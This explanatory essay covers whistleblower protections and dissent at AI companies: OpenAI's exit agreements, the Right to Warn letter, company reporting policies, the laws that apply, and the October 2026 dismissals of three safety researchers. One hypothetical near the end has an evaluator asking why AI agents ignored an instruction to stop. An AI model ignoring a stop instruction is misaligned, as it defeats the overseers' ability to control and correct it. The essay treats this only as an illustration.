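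OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. It promised to release them from the ban on criticising the company, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them, and to remove the ban from its standard exit papers. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved it. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had contained a similar ban. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing the ban since June and would not enforce it.

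These changes left confidentiality duties in place. Kokotajlo could call OpenAI reckless, but he could not reveal a confidential test result to show why. The law had not changed, so other AI companies could still ask their staff to agree to similar terms.

AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. While the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had promised not to voice them. The lack of public criticism from people who left OpenAI in those years is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

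### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* describes in more detail than AIWI does:

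1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
2. It will give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board and with regulators.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism.
4. It will not retaliate against current or former employees who make risk-related confidential information public after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company because it would sometimes excuse an employee for revealing secrets. A company could object that the employee alone decides when the other routes have failed, and that nobody can take back a trade secret once a newspaper has printed it. But without some such exception, a company has little to fear from ignoring its employees' internal reports.

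OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, Q&A sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) knows of no public outcome of the complaint.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it to thirteen pages in January 2026. The newer version (OpenAI, 2026) covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors. They can report misconduct, which means breaches of law or company policy and workplace dangers. They can also report an "AI safety concern", which OpenAI defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, so they can report one even when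 nobody has broken a rule.

OpenAI promises not to retaliate in either case, and counts firing, demoting or isolating someone as retaliation. However, its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a researcher whose rating falls after she objects to a launch would have to show that the objection was the reason. The State Department went further by prohibiting lower performance ratings for diplomats because of the views in a dissent message.

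OpenAI reviews misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it sets no deadlines and does not promise a formal investigation. Its compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

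Suppose a researcher at OpenAI thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will use the next model to build a weapon, while the executives responsible for the launch think it is 1%. They have all seen the same test results, and the launch complies with the law and company policy. The compliance team could find that the right people had made an informed decision, and close the matter. OpenAI would have listened to the researcher and would owe her protection from retaliation, but nobody would have to rule on whether she was right. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel would examine her argument and a senior manager would have to explain the decision to her.

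OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable, since a company cannot reopen every decision that someone dislikes. But people who have absorbed the same mistaken assumption can debate sincerely and still get the answer wrong, and a review of the procedure would not detect the mistake.

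In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI also listed serious gaps: OpenAI offers no appeal, does not explain how independent the compliance team is from executives, and does not say whether an employee could enforce the policy's promises in court. AIWI warns that an internal policy may not override US employment contracts, which usually let a company dismiss people at will.

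Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reporting policy Anthropic has published covers only the anonymous channel. The researcher in the example above could use the forum, but she would have no violation to report anonymously. AIWI also found it unclear on what legal basis Anthropic considers such internal reports protected from retaliation.

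Google DeepMind had not published a policy by late January 2026. Its staff may be well protected, but a researcher considering a job there could not compare its protections with those OpenAI promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scores how clearly they state that secrecy agreements don't block safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0.

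### What the law adds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees whose work includes addressing critical safety risks. They can tell the state's attorney general about breaches of the act and, according to OpenAI's policy, about potentially catastrophic safety issues. The act may therefore protect an employee who reports a severe enough danger even if the company has complied with every rule. A university researcher on secondment or an evaluator from METR would probably not count as an employee.

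According to AIWI's summary, the law requires companies to provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates during the investigation, report to officers and directors every quarter, and notify staff of their rights every year. AIWI could not find explicit commitments to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notices in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI may carry out these duties anyway, but staff who read only the policy would not know to expect a monthly update.

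The European Union's AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive for reports of breaches, and OpenAI's policy has an appendix on the directive. The directive's protection extends to former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, among others. Those it covers can report suspected breaches of EU law to the company or to a public authority. They can also go to the press or a civil society organization in limited circumstances, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time or when the public faces imminent danger. This resembles the fourth Right to Warn principle, but the directive covers breaches of law, so it would probably not help the researcher who estimates the danger at 5%.

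The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who follows her company's advice and raises a problem internally first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill some of these gaps. It would override secrecy agreements that stop employees from reporting AI risks, let employees sue in open court instead of private arbitration, and give them double back pay if they won. Congress had not passed the bill by late January 2026, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

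The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. This argument applies more strongly to disclosures to the press than to confidential reports to a government agency.

The table compares these routes. A dash means no information.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can report | Disagreement about risk when nobody has broken a rule |
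|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Anyone working for OpenAI | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Covered, but the review looks mainly at how the company decided |
| Anthropic's published policy | Employees | Possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | – |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who address critical safety risks | Breaches of the act and potentially catastrophic dangers | Covered only if the danger could be catastrophic |
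| EU directive | Current and former staff, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law | Not covered |
| US federal bill | Employees | AI risks, including security flaws | Possibly covered |

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After the researchers responded publicly, OpenAI added that they had violated clear policies and committed a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

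The researchers gave their side in a letter of 8 October to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. Each also described the circumstances of their dismissal.

Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

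Balesni had also been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, but the letter's defence of him concerns other work. He was seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still detect what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

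Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox, and she said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. As she describes it, her case did not involve METR, so the three dismissals should not all be described as a dispute about METR.

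The letter also denies that any of them leaked information for a September news article about OpenAI's newest models. It mentions a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, and says OpenAI never raised this with them.

### Agreed and disputed facts

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason, and that OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Neither side seems to dispute that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

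OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and how clear those rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe norms that had been standard a month earlier and an unprecedented investigation. They also disagree about the motive. Korbak connects his dismissal with METR, but OpenAI did not make that connection when it cited a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations to Forlini.

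Most of the details come from the researchers alone, because OpenAI has not publicly described the violations. It may have good reasons, such as protecting the information involved or the privacy of former staff. But outsiders are left with a detailed account and a general denial, and the more detailed account is not necessarily the more accurate one. The public knew just as little about an earlier case. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024) that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, but they could not establish what either had allegedly leaked.

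The Safety and Security Committee could settle the main question without publishing any secrets. It could read the investigation's findings, the written policies from that summer and the messages in question, then announce whether each researcher had broken a written rule in force at the time. The researchers would need a chance to answer the evidence before it announces anything.

The letter mainly concerned the effect on people who still worked at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the sudden dismissals and the lack of a clear explanation had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons but kept them private, a safety researcher who had talked to METR in August might decide to say less next time.

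The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised in September. No public evidence shows whether the dismissals affected those terms.

### When staff need to talk to outside evaluators

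A company has good reasons to control what its staff tell an evaluator. METR also works with Anthropic, so a careless remark about a training method could help a rival even if everyone means well. Details of a security flaw could help attackers. Managers need to know that an employee who disagrees with a decision won't send confidential documents to whichever outsider she trusts most.

An evaluator who hears only what managers have approved will mostly learn what the managers already know or want to reveal. In an investigation, the useful facts often come out in answers to unplanned follow-up questions. A staff contact who must clear every answer with a lawyer may take days to explain one line in a log, and may leave out her own doubts.

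The existing protections don't resolve this conflict. OpenAI lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company, but the examples it gives are all government bodies, which METR is not. It also lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who talks to METR therefore depends on the company's authorization.

Suppose a company makes an engineer the contact for an outside investigation and tells her to be helpful. The evaluator asks why a group of AI agents ignored an instruction to stop. An honest answer involves an unreleased training method, so she explains it. Her manager, who had expected her to hand over logs and answer questions about them, considers this a leak. She thinks she did what the company asked. Both may be sincere, because nobody had decided in advance whether being helpful included disclosing training methods.

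The fired researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A company could do this with a short rule that the staff contact and the evaluator both sign before work begins. The table gives one possible version.

| Information | Who may share it with the evaluator | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, settings and events within the scope of the investigation | Any named contact | Keep a record of it |
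| The contact's own view of the risk | Any named contact | Label it as a personal view |
| Unreleased models and training methods | A named contact with approval | The company answers within one working day, and the evaluator may publish the fact of a refusal |
| Passwords, private correspondence and legal advice | Nobody without written permission from the legal team | None |

The rule should name someone outside the team under investigation to settle doubtful cases in writing. If a researcher follows that person's answer when making a contact, the company should not be able to discipline her for the contact, even if it later regrets the answer. New restrictions should apply only from the day she receives them. If she makes a mistake and reports it promptly, the company should correct it and keep her in her job unless it can show that she acted deliberately.

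In the engineer's case, the rule would have required her to ask the company before explaining the training method. If the company had approved, her manager could not have called the explanation a leak. If it had refused, the evaluator could have told the public that the company withheld part of the explanation. If she had explained the method without asking, the company would have had a much stronger case against her.

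If managers can read the record of what staff share with the evaluator, they will know who reported an embarrassing failure. The company could have the board's safety committee hold the record and open it only when someone alleges a breach. The committee could also review any plan to dismiss a contact during an investigation or soon after, as the panel proposed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would do for recent dissenters.

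A company could also write a rule so narrow that its staff can tell the evaluator almost nothing. OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo is clear but restrictive. Even a narrow rule has some value if the evaluator reads it before agreeing to the work and can publish it, because readers then know how much weight to give the findings. The rule also protects the contact, who no longer has to guess what they are allowed to say.

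### How much staff use and trust these protections

None of the three companies appears to publish how many safety concerns its staff report or what happens to those concerns, so outsiders know far less about dissent at these companies than at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not promise to give figures on these concerns to the board, employees or the public.

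AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. Its pending survey with Coventry University could show how common this is, but the people most afraid of their employer may not respond.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people used each route without facing retaliation.

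There is some evidence that OpenAI's staff were willing to disagree in public before the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to object to a launch.

Public dissent has not ended the careers of the people who signed the Right to Warn letter by name. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI before the letter, now work at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton and Kokotajlo run research organizations. But these are talented people in a field short of researchers, and nearly all of them had already left the company they were criticizing. Nobody outside knows what happened to the four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously.

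Former employees also have more chances to speak to lawmakers. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify at the request of the City Council's speaker, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. But he can describe only what he saw before he left in September. As companies release new models, lawmakers will need to hear from current employees.

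Each year, a company could publish the number of safety concerns it received, the typical reply time, how many concerns led to a change, and how many of the employees known to have raised one still worked there a year later. These figures would help staff decide whether to trust the reporting channel. SB 53 already requires quarterly reports to directors, so the extra work would be small. A company with very few reports could combine several years to avoid identifying anyone.

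OpenAI could ask its staff anonymously whether they think it is safe to speak up. The answers would be better evidence of fear than a fall in reports after October 2026, which could have other causes. If the company asked the same question before October, it could compare how the answers of safety staff and other staff changed. If only safety staff had become less likely to say it is safe, that would support the letter's claim about a chilling effect.
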